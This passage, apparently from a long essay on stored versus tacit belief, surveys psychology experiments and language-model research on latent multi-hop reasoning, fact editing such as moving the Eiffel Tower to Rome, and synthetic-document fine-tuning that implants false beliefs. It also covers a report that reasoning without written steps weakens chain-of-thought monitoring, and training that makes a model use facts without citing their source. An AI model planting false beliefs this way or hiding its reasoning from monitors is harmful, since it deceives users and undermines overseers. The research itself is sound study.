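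The man's belief that he has never shaken Nixon's hand doesn't fit easily into the usual division between stored and tacit beliefs. He would be startled to see a photograph of the handshake, so it is natural to say that he already believed it had never happened. But this belief depends on what he hasn't stored as well as on what he has. In Konolige's model, adding a sentence to a person's base can give her new beliefs but can't remove any that she could already derive, whereas a single memory of shaking Nixon's hand would remove this one. Dennett's readers may likewise have believed that wild zebras don't wear overcoats because they had never heard of one that did, and would have heard if there were any.

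### From averages to one person's memory

The experiments partly answer Schwitzgebel's charge, because Murphy and colleagues could tell retrieval from inference by timing people, at least when they controlled what those people had learned. But Schwitzgebel asked what a particular person has stored, such as whether Cynthia has a record of the beer, of the Lucky Lager, of both or of neither.

Timing is poorly suited to that question. Collins and Quillian found differences of around a tenth of a second, so an experimenter would need to average over many answers to detect them. But Cynthia can answer a question for the first time only once. After that, she may have stored the answer, and asking her again would measure a memory the experiment created. Averaging over other people wouldn't help either, because they may have stored different things. Murphy and colleagues suggest that someone very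 familiar with killer whales might store the fact that they breathe air, but would not store the same fact about robins.

Statistical methods have a similar limit. Schroeder, Richter and Hoever (2008) had people read long factual texts and then judge whether statements were plausible and how they related to the text. They analysed the judgements with multinomial models, which estimate how often different mental processes produce people's answers. Such a model can estimate how often people relied on memory, but it doesn't show what any one reader had stored.

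The psychologist John Anderson raised a more general difficulty in 1978. A theory about what people store predicts their answers only when combined with a theory about how they use what they store. If the predictions fail, a theorist can often keep the first theory and change the second. The feature lists and the network of categories survived in this way for decades.

Some theories of memory do without separate records. In 2004 Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a neural network that learned about plants and animals. Given a canary and a signal for the kind of information wanted, it could produce "wings", "yellow" or "bird". The same set of connections produces all the answers, some more strongly than others. No unit stands for canaries, and no link runs from canaries to birds. Murphy and colleagues found that their results with the cartoon bugs broadly fitted this theory, though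 it was not meant to explain how people memorise sentences about ZIMs and HOBNIKs.

If people's knowledge of familiar animals works like this, there may be no fact about whether they store "canaries have skin" or infer it. Psychologists cannot yet trace the connections in a living person's brain in enough detail to find out whether it does work this way.

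## What a language model stores and what it computes when asked

Developers publish the weights of some language models, so researchers can read and alter every connection in them. Researchers can also choose what a model learns, whereas psychologists can control what people know only by using made-up material like the ZIMs and HOBNIKs. Researchers can therefore teach a model two facts and test whether it already stores what follows from them or must work it out when asked.

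Chalmers suggests that a model's dispositional attitudes are in its weights. If so, they are not stored there as sentences. A single weight is a number, such as 0.013, that affects the model's answers on many subjects, so no one weight records that Paris is the capital of France.

In a fairly loose sense, therefore, a model has stored a fact if the fact appeared in its training text and the model now gives it in reply to a direct question, however the question is worded. This still fits the idea of a record in usable form, provided that a record can be spread over many weights and share them with other records, as Steiner thought. A consequence that the model gives immediately, but that never appeared in its training text, is the closest thing it has to a tacit belief.

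### How a model recalls one fact

Suppose a model has to continue the text "The capital of France is". Each layer of the network has two main parts. The *attention* part carries information from one word's position to another's, and the *feed-forward* part processes each position separately. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, describe a process of broad recall followed by selection, which would work roughly like this:

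1. The model turns each word into a list of numbers, which the layers then adjust one after another.
2. In the early layers, the feed-forward parts add information that the model associates with France. This might include its language and its continent as well as its capital.
3. In the later layers, the attention parts pick out the information that bears on the question and carry it to the last word, "is".
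4. The model converts the final numbers at "is" into a score for every possible next word, and "Paris" gets the highest.

This account builds on work by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 and Mor Geva and colleagues in 2023. Meng's group used *causal tracing*, which disturbs a model's activations to find which ones its answer depends on. Liu and colleagues use a version with three runs. They first run the question normally and note the probability of the right answer, then run it again with random noise added to the numbers for the subject, here "France". Finally, they repeat the normal run but replace one activation with its value from the noisy run. If the probability of "Paris" drops from 0.9 to 0.3, that activation contributed 0.6 to the probability.

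According to Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, earlier work suggests that models store facts mostly in the feed-forward parts of a few neighbouring layers. That gives a fact a rough location, but one it shares with many other facts that the same layers help the model recall.

### Representing a fact or looking up an answer

A sceptic might say that the model has no information about France and has only memorised which words tend to follow which. The extreme case would be Block's machine, with its list of every conversation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that at least some of what language models do depends on representations instead. Yetman gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something:

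- *Information.* The state carries information about the thing.
- *Exploitability.* The system can use that information in a way that fits its content. Someone who navigates by a map of Toronto does this, but someone who mops up milk with it does not.
- *Behaviour.* Using the information enables the system to behave robustly, so that small changes in the circumstances don't throw it off.
- *Role.* The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. The map also carries information about the ink at the printer's, but that has nothing to do with how its owner gets around.

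The first condition has an exact form. The information that Y carries about X is

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) measures how uncertain X is, and H(X | Y) measures how uncertain it remains once we know Y. Suppose a question is equally likely to be about France or Italy, which is one bit of uncertainty. If some activation is always high for France and low for Italy, reading it removes all the uncertainty, so it carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

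The behaviour doesn't have to succeed. Someone who always aligned the map the wrong way round would reliably get lost, but would still have a map. Yetman also leaves open whether a model's representations are beliefs.

A question whose answer cannot have been in the model's training data tests these conditions better than asking for the capital of France. A model that answers the France question correctly in fifty different wordings might have memorised the answer to each one.

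### Teaching a model two facts separately

Suppose researchers train a model on two invented facts, in separate documents: Ada is married to Boris, and Boris lives in Cardiff. They then ask the model where Ada's spouse lives. No document mentions both Ada and Cardiff, so if the model reliably answers such questions immediately, it must be combining the facts internally.

The model might instead need to write "Ada is married to Boris. Boris lives in Cardiff." Researchers call such written steps a *chain of thought*. Writing the steps splits the problem into two easier ones. Once "Boris" is in the text, the model can read the name and only has to recall where he lives. Experimenters prevent the model from writing these steps by requiring it to answer immediately.

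Balesni and colleagues ran this test with 693 trios of two people and a city. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They added the facts to four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) by *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model. For 450 of the trios, the training text also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to join facts. For the other 243, the text included only the two single facts, each in 30 wordings.

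The models recalled the single facts about these 243 trios perfectly. They also did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two models where the researchers could check, the right city was no more probable than a city taken at random from the other answers, so these models were not narrowly missing the right answer.

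One possible explanation is that the model stored the facts in the wrong order. A network runs through its layers once for each word it produces, so it must find Boris before it reaches the layers that hold his city. If facts were scattered over the layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the model should answer about half the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues tested the explanation anyway by training only the earlier layers on the first facts and only the later layers on the second. The model still failed. They also trained it to form the spouse's name in a middle layer, but it learned to do this only for the people in the training questions.

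The model could answer some of the questions without written steps when the two facts appeared in the same training document, perhaps because it had learned a direct link from Russ to Showing. It also did better when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts, it answered about 20 per cent of these two-hop questions without written steps. It knew only about 65 per cent of the real facts, so it could not have scored much above 65 per cent by combining facts.

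This is good evidence that a language model can join facts it learned separately, but it doesn't explain why two invented facts are so much harder to join than one invented and one real. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the form of the intermediate name. The model learns to produce "Boris" as an output from "Ada is married to Boris", and learns to respond to "Boris" as an input from "Boris lives in Cardiff". Unless the two forms match, producing the name internally doesn't help the model find his city. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it as an input.

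Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a related problem, the *reversal curse*, in 2023. A model that has learned a fact in one direction may be unable to give it in the other, so it might answer "Boris" when asked who Ada's spouse is, but fail to answer "Ada" when asked who Boris's spouse is. A person who believed that Ada was married to Boris would normally answer both questions. Balesni and colleagues cite studies that found the curse in models trained on ordinary text as well as on invented facts, and they arranged their shared documents to avoid it. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show whether the newest models have the same problem.

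### Practice at joining facts

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all the text their models were trained on. They invented 100,000 people, gave each six facts (such as a birthday and an employer), a friend and an enemy, and trained small models from scratch on text about them. For one group of people, the text also included sentences that joined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born, while for a second group it included only single facts.

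With the most helpful mixture of text, a model with 124 million weights correctly answered 76 per cent of two-hop questions about people in the first group, excluding people it had already been trained to answer questions about. For the second group, it answered only about 1 per cent correctly, although it could answer 82 per cent of the questions about single facts. It failed on questions that required three facts for both groups.

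The form of the extra text also mattered. Adding only sentences that named the friend, like "Zinedine's closest friend, Thierry, was born in June", left the model's score at 2 per cent. Sentences that left out the friend's name raised it to 54 per cent. But these sentences state the answer to a two-hop question, so the model may have stored some of the answers directly. Karmim and colleagues conclude that it learned associations about particular people and not a general method.

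The first group therefore resembles Kaye's Romulus more than Remus. The model correctly answered questions about their friends' birthdays, but it probably didn't infer the answers from the individual facts it had learned.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that a small model learned to join only some facts. They trained an eight-layer network on facts about invented entities and on a selection of two-hop questions. Then they tested it on new two-hop questions, sorted by whether the training questions had used each of the two facts.

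| Training questions used the first fact | Training questions used the second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The network could thus answer a two-hop question that identified Boris in a new way, but only if its training had included other two-hop questions whose second step was from Boris to Cardiff. The reason seems to be that the two kinds of question require different layers to find the city. When the network learns the single fact that Boris lives in Cardiff, its lower layers find "Cardiff" and its upper layers only turn the result into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers have to find Boris first, so the upper layers have to find the city, which they have not learned to do for Boris without that training.

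When Zhang and colleagues made the network's top four layers share weights with its bottom four, so that it in effect ran the same layers twice, it succeeded on all four kinds of question. But repeating layers isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) invented two separate worlds and trained small models on all the single facts about both, but on two-hop sentences about only one. A standard model and two designs that repeat their layers each correctly answered at most 1.2 per cent of the two-hop questions about the other world.

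Zhang and Chen then built models that convert the interim answer back into the form a word has when the model reads it. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly, which supports the idea that the mismatch between output and input is part of the problem. However, they did so only when the training rewarded nothing except the final answer. When the models were trained to predict every word, as language models are, the most successful version reached an average peak of 78 per cent and then got worse at combining the two facts, even though it could still recall both.

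### Looking for the intermediate answer

If a model answers the question about Ada's spouse by first finding Boris, its activations should show some sign of Boris along the way. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for such signs in Llama 3 3B. They used the *logit lens*, which takes the model's last step, where it converts activations into word scores, and applies it to an earlier layer to show which words already score highly there.

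In one task, the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word. For "bogus", the opposite is "authentic" and the correct answer is "auténtico". The English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. In another task, the model had to give the year in which a film's director was born. The director's name did not appear, even when the model got the year right. Most individual answers showed either a strong sign of the intermediate answer or almost none.

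In the Spanish task, the model apparently has something like the intermediate thought that Fodor's theory requires. In the film task, it may have a direct link from the film to the year, which would make the answer closer to a stored fact than to an inference. Or it may have represented the director in a form the logit lens doesn't detect. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models tended to skip the intermediate answer when a single, simple shift in the space of word meanings would take them from question to answer. How often a model showed the intermediate answer in a task was only weakly related to its accuracy.

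Liu and colleagues found even less sign of orderly steps in longer chains. They studied questions that required up to four facts, using GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, and copied activations into a second prompt to see what the model would write from them. With four facts, but not with two, they could often detect the final answer in an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer. They think the model recalls a range of loosely relevant facts early on, and that some of these partly indicate the answer before the model has worked through the chain.

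A right answer is therefore poor evidence that a model joined two facts, unless the researchers have ruled out shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to rule them out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. One of their questions was which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The best models joined the facts in 80 per cent of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5 per cent when it was a year.

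Some wrong answers, however, suggest that a model completed only the first step. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights on 20 pairs of well-known facts. The models knew nearly all the individual facts but could join only 11 to 14 of the pairs, depending on the model and the wording. A typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. Similarly, the activations of the eight-layer network that Zhang and colleagues trained contained the intermediate entity by the fifth layer, but the network could not always use it.

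### Facts in the prompt

All these questions concern facts stored in the weights. A model can also get facts from its *prompt*, the text someone gives it to respond to. It holds these facts only in its activations, unless it had already learned them. A model that combines two facts from its prompt is more like someone drawing a conclusion from a page in front of her than someone who already believed both facts.

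*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations using real facts from the database Wikidata, linked into chains, as in "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" In one condition, the models had to rely on memory, and the researchers used a chain only if the model could answer a question about each fact in it. In the other, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed in with 16 irrelevant chains. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

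DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models were right every time with two facts in the prompt, but only 37 to 64 per cent of the time from memory. With four facts, Kimi was right 81 per cent of the time from the prompt, while no model got more than 12 per cent from memory. With six facts, the models got 4 to 29 per cent from the prompt and 2 to 6 per cent from memory.

Having the facts in the prompt doesn't make every question easy. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points and asked them to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron succeeded only 9 to 40 per cent of the time, although they could almost always name a point one step away.

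Smaller models may fail even with very simple prompts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion weights on ordinary text and tested them before any further training. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of one of the later three, and none reliably beat the 33 per cent they would get by guessing. The largest of the standard models reached about 50 per cent when the prompt contained nothing else, but lost most of this advantage when the prompt also included 500 words or pieces of words as background.

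The perfect scores in Detkov and colleagues' study came from different models and a different task, so the two results don't conflict. Together they suggest that joining two facts is a skill a model may or may not have, even when it is given both facts.

### Newer and larger models

In the Llama 3 family, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the share of known pairs of facts that a model failed to join fell from 72 per cent with 1 billion weights to 39 per cent with 405 billion. Experiments on small models therefore do not show that language models in general cannot join stored facts. Size alone does not explain the results, since the share did not fall between the models with 70 and 405 billion weights.

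Karmim and colleagues argue that making a model larger cannot replace missing practice. That may be right, but a frontier model may have had the practice that a small model in an experiment lacked, because it was trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, which is full of remarks about people's spouses, friends and employers.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested larger models on real facts in unlikely combinations. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5 per cent. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of those and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. There is a small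 chance that Gemini's score is too high, because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning in the normal way and had to discard answers that came with visible reasoning.

Later models have surpassed these results. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without a chain of thought*, Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, most of them newly invented. One asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra was right every time and Sol 30 per cent of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70 per cent and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through the city where Einstein was born, Astra's score fell to 20 per cent.

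Subramani estimates that Astra can combine four or five facts, some of them fairly rare, while Sol can combine two or three. The test was informal, but each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, and Astra never did worse than Sol. Astra runs some of its layers more than once, and Subramani suspects this helps by giving it several chances to retrieve facts from the early layers. That would fit with Zhang and colleagues' success with repeated layers. According to Subramani, OpenAI says Astra does better because it is more intelligent, not because of the repetition.

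The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well AI models solve maths problems without writing out their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. This ability matters to people who oversee AI systems partly by reading their written reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this oversight is getting harder.

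We can't judge how many stored facts a model can combine by how well it does maths. A person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the hardest of Subramani's questions, but Astra often got them wrong.

### What a model has ready

A person already believes something she hasn't stored if she is ready to use it, without stopping to work it out, in enough of the situations where it matters. For a language model, the closest equivalent to stopping to work something out is writing out steps. We can use an access table like Elga and Rayo's to describe what the fine-tuned models in Balesni and colleagues' main experiment were ready to use, with Ada and Boris in place of the invented people.

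| What the model has to do | What it can use |
|---|---|
| Say who Ada is married to | Ada is married to Boris. |
| Say where Boris lives | Boris lives in Cardiff. |
| Say immediately where Ada's spouse lives | Neither fact |
| Write out steps, then say where Ada's spouse lives | Both facts, one after the other |

Such a model resembles Jack, who could say who Beatrice Ogden was but not who lived in 23-H. It has stored two facts about Ada and Boris but can't readily produce what follows from them, so by this standard it has at most a disposition to form the belief that Ada's spouse lives in Cardiff.

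People may also work out what follows from newly learned facts when they are asked. The students who memorised sentences about ZIMs needed about two extra seconds when they had to combine two of them, which suggests they hadn't worked out the answer beforehand. They did this silently, whereas Balesni and colleagues' models had to write out their reasoning.

Other consequences are ready in the ordinary sense. If the best models can usually go straight from a landmark to the capital of the country it is in, they don't need a separate record linking the two. Most models need to write out the steps for longer chains, and for chains in which an intermediate answer is something like a year. How much a model can infer without writing out steps depends on the model as well as on the facts. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had stored the same facts about Belgrade and its airport, Astra would have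 many more of their consequences ready.

A longer prompt can also improve a model's answers, even when the added text contains nothing useful. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, and the models still had to answer immediately. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-hop questions from 46 to 60 per cent, presumably because the extra text let it do more computation before answering. If a model can name the right element only when 300 irrelevant numbers follow the question, it is hard to say whether it had the answer ready.

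## Changing one fact in a model and checking what follows

If Cynthia learned that the four bottles in her fridge door had been poured away, she would also stop believing that there was beer in the kitchen and in the house. If a tacit belief depends on a stored one, changing the stored belief should change the tacit one too. Nobody can rewrite a single memory in a person's brain to check this, but researchers can come much closer with a language model by changing what it has stored about one thing and asking it about others.

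### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The standard example is to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If its other answers depend on a record of where the tower is, several of them should change:

- The tower is in Italy.
- A tourist who wants to see it should fly to Rome.
- The answer to "Which famous iron tower is in Rome?" is the Eiffel Tower.
- A visitor to Paris can't climb it.

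Other answers should stay the same. The tower is still about 330 metres tall, Paris is still the capital of France, and the Louvre is still in Paris. Visitors should still pay for their tickets in euros, because Italy also uses the euro.

Some questions about what follows from a changed fact have no right answer. For example, the statement that the tower is in Rome doesn't alone settle whether engineers built it there or moved it, or what now stands in its old place.

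In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues created RippleEdits, a set of tests for this kind of checking. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the six RippleEdits criteria, and most of the examples below apply them to the tower.

| Criterion | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Logical generalisation** | Facts that follow from the meaning of the relation | Rome contains the Eiffel Tower. |
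| **Compositionality I** | Joining the new fact to a fact about the new answer | The Eiffel Tower is in Italy. |
| **Compositionality II** | Joining the new fact to one that identifies its subject | The tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair is in Rome. |
| **Subject aliasing** | Other names for the subject | La tour Eiffel is in Rome. |
| **Preservation** | Other right answers to the same question | A model that learns of a woman's third brother still names the first two. |
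| **Relation specificity** | Other facts about the subject | The tower is about 330 metres tall. |

### Editing the weights directly

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed individual facts by altering the weights in a model's feed-forward parts. Each of these parts includes a grid of weights, *W*, that turns one list of numbers, the *key*, into another, the *value*. The key for "Eiffel Tower" produces a value that carries information about the tower, including its location. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing, works roughly as follows:

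1. Put the words "Eiffel Tower" in many different contexts and average the keys they produce. Call the result *k*\*.
2. Search for a value, *v*\*, that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".
3. Change the weights so that *k*\* produces *v*\*.

The new weights are

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*u*ᵀ,

where *u* is a list of numbers scaled so that *u*ᵀ*k*\* = 1. Given the key *k*\*, the new weights produce *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) = *v*\*, as intended. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) multiplied by *u*ᵀ*k*. The method keeps this multiplier small for most other keys, but cannot make it zero for all of them.

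The edited model wrote that the tower was across from St Peter's Basilica. According to Chalmers, it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. The edit included nothing about churches or flights, so the model may well have inferred these answers from the changed fact.

Many other consequences of an edit did not follow. Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, tried such edits mostly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the prompt named the tower. When the prompt mentioned only Rome, the model produced text about the Colosseum instead. When the prompt was about Paris, the model still placed the tower there. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, but the model still gave French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

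Thibodeau also made the model say that cheese came from cow dung. This edit had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it affected some individual cheeses. An edit to "cheddar" changed the model's predictions about "cheese" even more than its predictions about cheddar. The formula suggests that this happens because an edit affects other words according to how much their keys overlap with the edited word's key, which is a poor guide to what follows from the edited fact. The key for "cheddar" can overlap with the key for "cheese" more than the key for "fromage" does, even though "fromage" means the same thing as "cheese".

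Cohen and colleagues found that editing a fact in a model often failed to update the facts that depended on it. Early tests could miss such failures because they looked only at the next few words a model produced. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues found that scores on these tests had very little relation to how edited models performed when writing longer texts.

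Researchers have since learned to edit thousands of facts at once, but models still have trouble with what follows from an edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* used RippleEdits to test two models that write by filling in blanks instead of adding one word at a time. On logical generalisation, one scored 33 per cent over only nine successful edits and the other 50 per cent over only eight, so the scores are rough. Edits also still cause unwanted changes. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same thing from effects on seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents in a similar way.

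### What a failed consequence shows

The edit may have only made "Rome" a likely word after "Eiffel Tower", without making the model believe the tower was in Rome. That could explain the Colosseum answer, but not why a model put the tower opposite St Peter's. Some edits do seem this crude. After one that moved the Louvre to Rome, a model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

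The model might instead have a narrow belief, which it can use only when the prompt contains the tower's name. Its access table would resemble the one for David Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway. This interpretation fits Thibodeau's results well, though a belief that depends on one name is narrower than the fragments most people have.

The model might also have the new fact in usable form but fail to draw the inference. Unedited models often cannot combine two facts they have learned unless they write out the steps. If the original model couldn't infer that the tower was in France without writing out the steps, we learn little about the edit when the edited model can't infer that it is in Italy. Researchers can check for this by also testing the model before the edit, and by letting the edited model write out its steps. If it then writes that the tower is in Rome, that Rome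 is in Italy, and that the tower is therefore in Italy, its earlier failure was only in combining the facts.

The failure in the reverse direction also suggests how the original model stored the fact. If the model could name the tower in Paris both before and after the edit, that answer presumably didn't depend on what the edit changed. The model may have stored the answer separately, after learning it from sentences that mention Paris first. It may therefore have stored "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris has the Eiffel Tower" as two facts, although a reader would take them to express the same one.

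Editing a model can provide evidence that timing people's answers cannot. Schwitzgebel asked which of Cynthia's beliefs about beer are stored and which she derives. Researchers can change one record in a model and see which answers change with it. But they must check that each changed answer follows from the new fact, because an edit can also disturb answers that merely have similar keys. If a map-like record held all the locations, editing the Eiffel Tower's location would change the model's answers about both its country and its distance from the Louvre. Thibodeau's results are hard to reconcile with GPT-2 using a single map for every question.

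### Training on documents about a false fact

Editing changes one association, but people usually learn a surprising fact from sources that explain it and mention some of its consequences. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) imitated this kind of learning in *Believe It or Not* with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They had one model write tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true, then trained a second model on them.

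For each claim, the researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. These descriptions settled some of the questions that changing the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square.

They implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts came in four kinds:

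- *Egregious* facts conflict with basic knowledge, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.
- *Subtle* facts sound plausible to a non-expert, such as that Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane.
- Some facts concerned events before the model's training data ended, such as that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022.
- Others concerned events after that date, about which the model had no contrary information.

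The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive instructions and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit, a newer technique than Meng and colleagues'. For synthetic documents, they mixed 40,000 documents about the fact with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers then measured what they call *belief depth* in three ways. To test generality, they gave the model tasks to which the fact was relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked it to estimate quantities several steps removed from the fact, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which the fact would affect because hotter ovens wear out sooner. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text containing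 the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they examined whether the model's activations represented the claim in the same way as true statements.

| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Keeps it when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | Usually | Often gives it up |
| **Direct editing** | Seldom | Seldom |
| **Synthetic documents** | Usually, except for egregious facts | Usually, except for some egregious facts |

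The prompted models show why checking consequences isn't enough. One generated text stating that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. When the researchers told it that the text came from a model with false beliefs and asked what was wrong, its answer was that 59 per cent of voters had rejected the amendment, so it had been able to use the true result all along.

Direct editing did worst, and making many more edits per claim didn't reliably help. Editing techniques work best on short associations, such as which city a tower is in, and these claims were more like stories. That makes the comparison somewhat unfair to direct editing, although a person can learn a story.

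Models trained on documents were hard to argue out of their false facts. When the researchers had one of these models reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), its belief in the false facts did not consistently weaken. It reversed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases, sometimes from the truth to the falsehood. One model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

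### How much practice a belief needs

A model usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to adopt a false fact. Egregious facts needed more documents and a wider variety of them. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training the same but used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, the model's belief in this claim, as measured by direct questions, fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

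With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, a model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on many kinds of document. But it did much worse on tasks that depended on the fact indirectly.

Varied documents may help the model retrieve the fact in more situations, or they may state more of its consequences, so that the model stores them and doesn't have to infer them. An article about professional bakeries, for example, might well mention how quickly their ovens wear out. The small models trained on invented people may have learned some of their answers this way. Slocum and colleagues did not separate the two explanations, so their measure of generality may count stored consequences as tacit beliefs.

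The documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This is hard to explain by stored consequences. These larger models apparently had the link between languages that GPT-2 lacked for "cheese" and "fromage".

The best predictor of whether a model came to believe a fact was how probable the original model rated it. This explained about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most measures. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of each document saying that its purpose was to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in highly implausible facts but made little difference to plausible ones, although the models could identify the documents as false when asked. This resembles the sleeper effect in people.

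The model that learned the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. It had the belief for some tasks but not for others, much as with Juliet and racial equality.

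### Believing and playing along

A model that behaves as if cakes bake at 450°F might only be role-playing that belief. To look for signs of this, Slocum and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They trained the probes on ordinary facts and applied them to the implanted ones. Whether a false claim was implanted by prompting or with synthetic documents, the probes usually classified it as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

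Prompted models often abandoned their claims when challenged, so passing this test doesn't establish a firm belief. A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted in the same way. New probes, trained on some of the implanted facts and tested on others, detected most of the false ones but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove disbelief either, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of those words.

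Slocum and colleagues also told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when told to scrutinise its answers, whereas the models trained on documents held on to most claims. This suggests that the trained models weren't pretending in the ordinary way. But a model could learn to play a part so thoroughly that it never drops it, and *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot tell such a model from one that believes the claim.

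In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any fact placed in a special label in its prompt, rather than training a new model for each fact. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the label. On simple questions about facts absent from the training, the share of answers showing belief rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

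The label might read that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. To show belief, the model would have to account for the altitude when planning a visit to Canada's capital, without explaining where it got the idea. It often succeeded at such tasks, but when challenged repeatedly, it gave up facts more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for relying on the fact without mentioning the label. They point out that this could teach the model to stop citing its source without making it believe the fact any more than before, so they also used a *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens, to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared among those that the model's middle layers pointed towards. In the original model, a false fact in the label made such words appear, but in the trained model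 they appeared no more often for a false fact than for a true one. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't hiding disbelief, though a model might register disbelief in a form this method doesn't detect.

### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Even two sincere believers who agree now may differ in how easily they would change their minds. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the number of new observations that a belief can balance its *weight*, and they measured it with coins. An observer who starts with no idea how biased a coin is, and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, should give the next toss a probability of heads of

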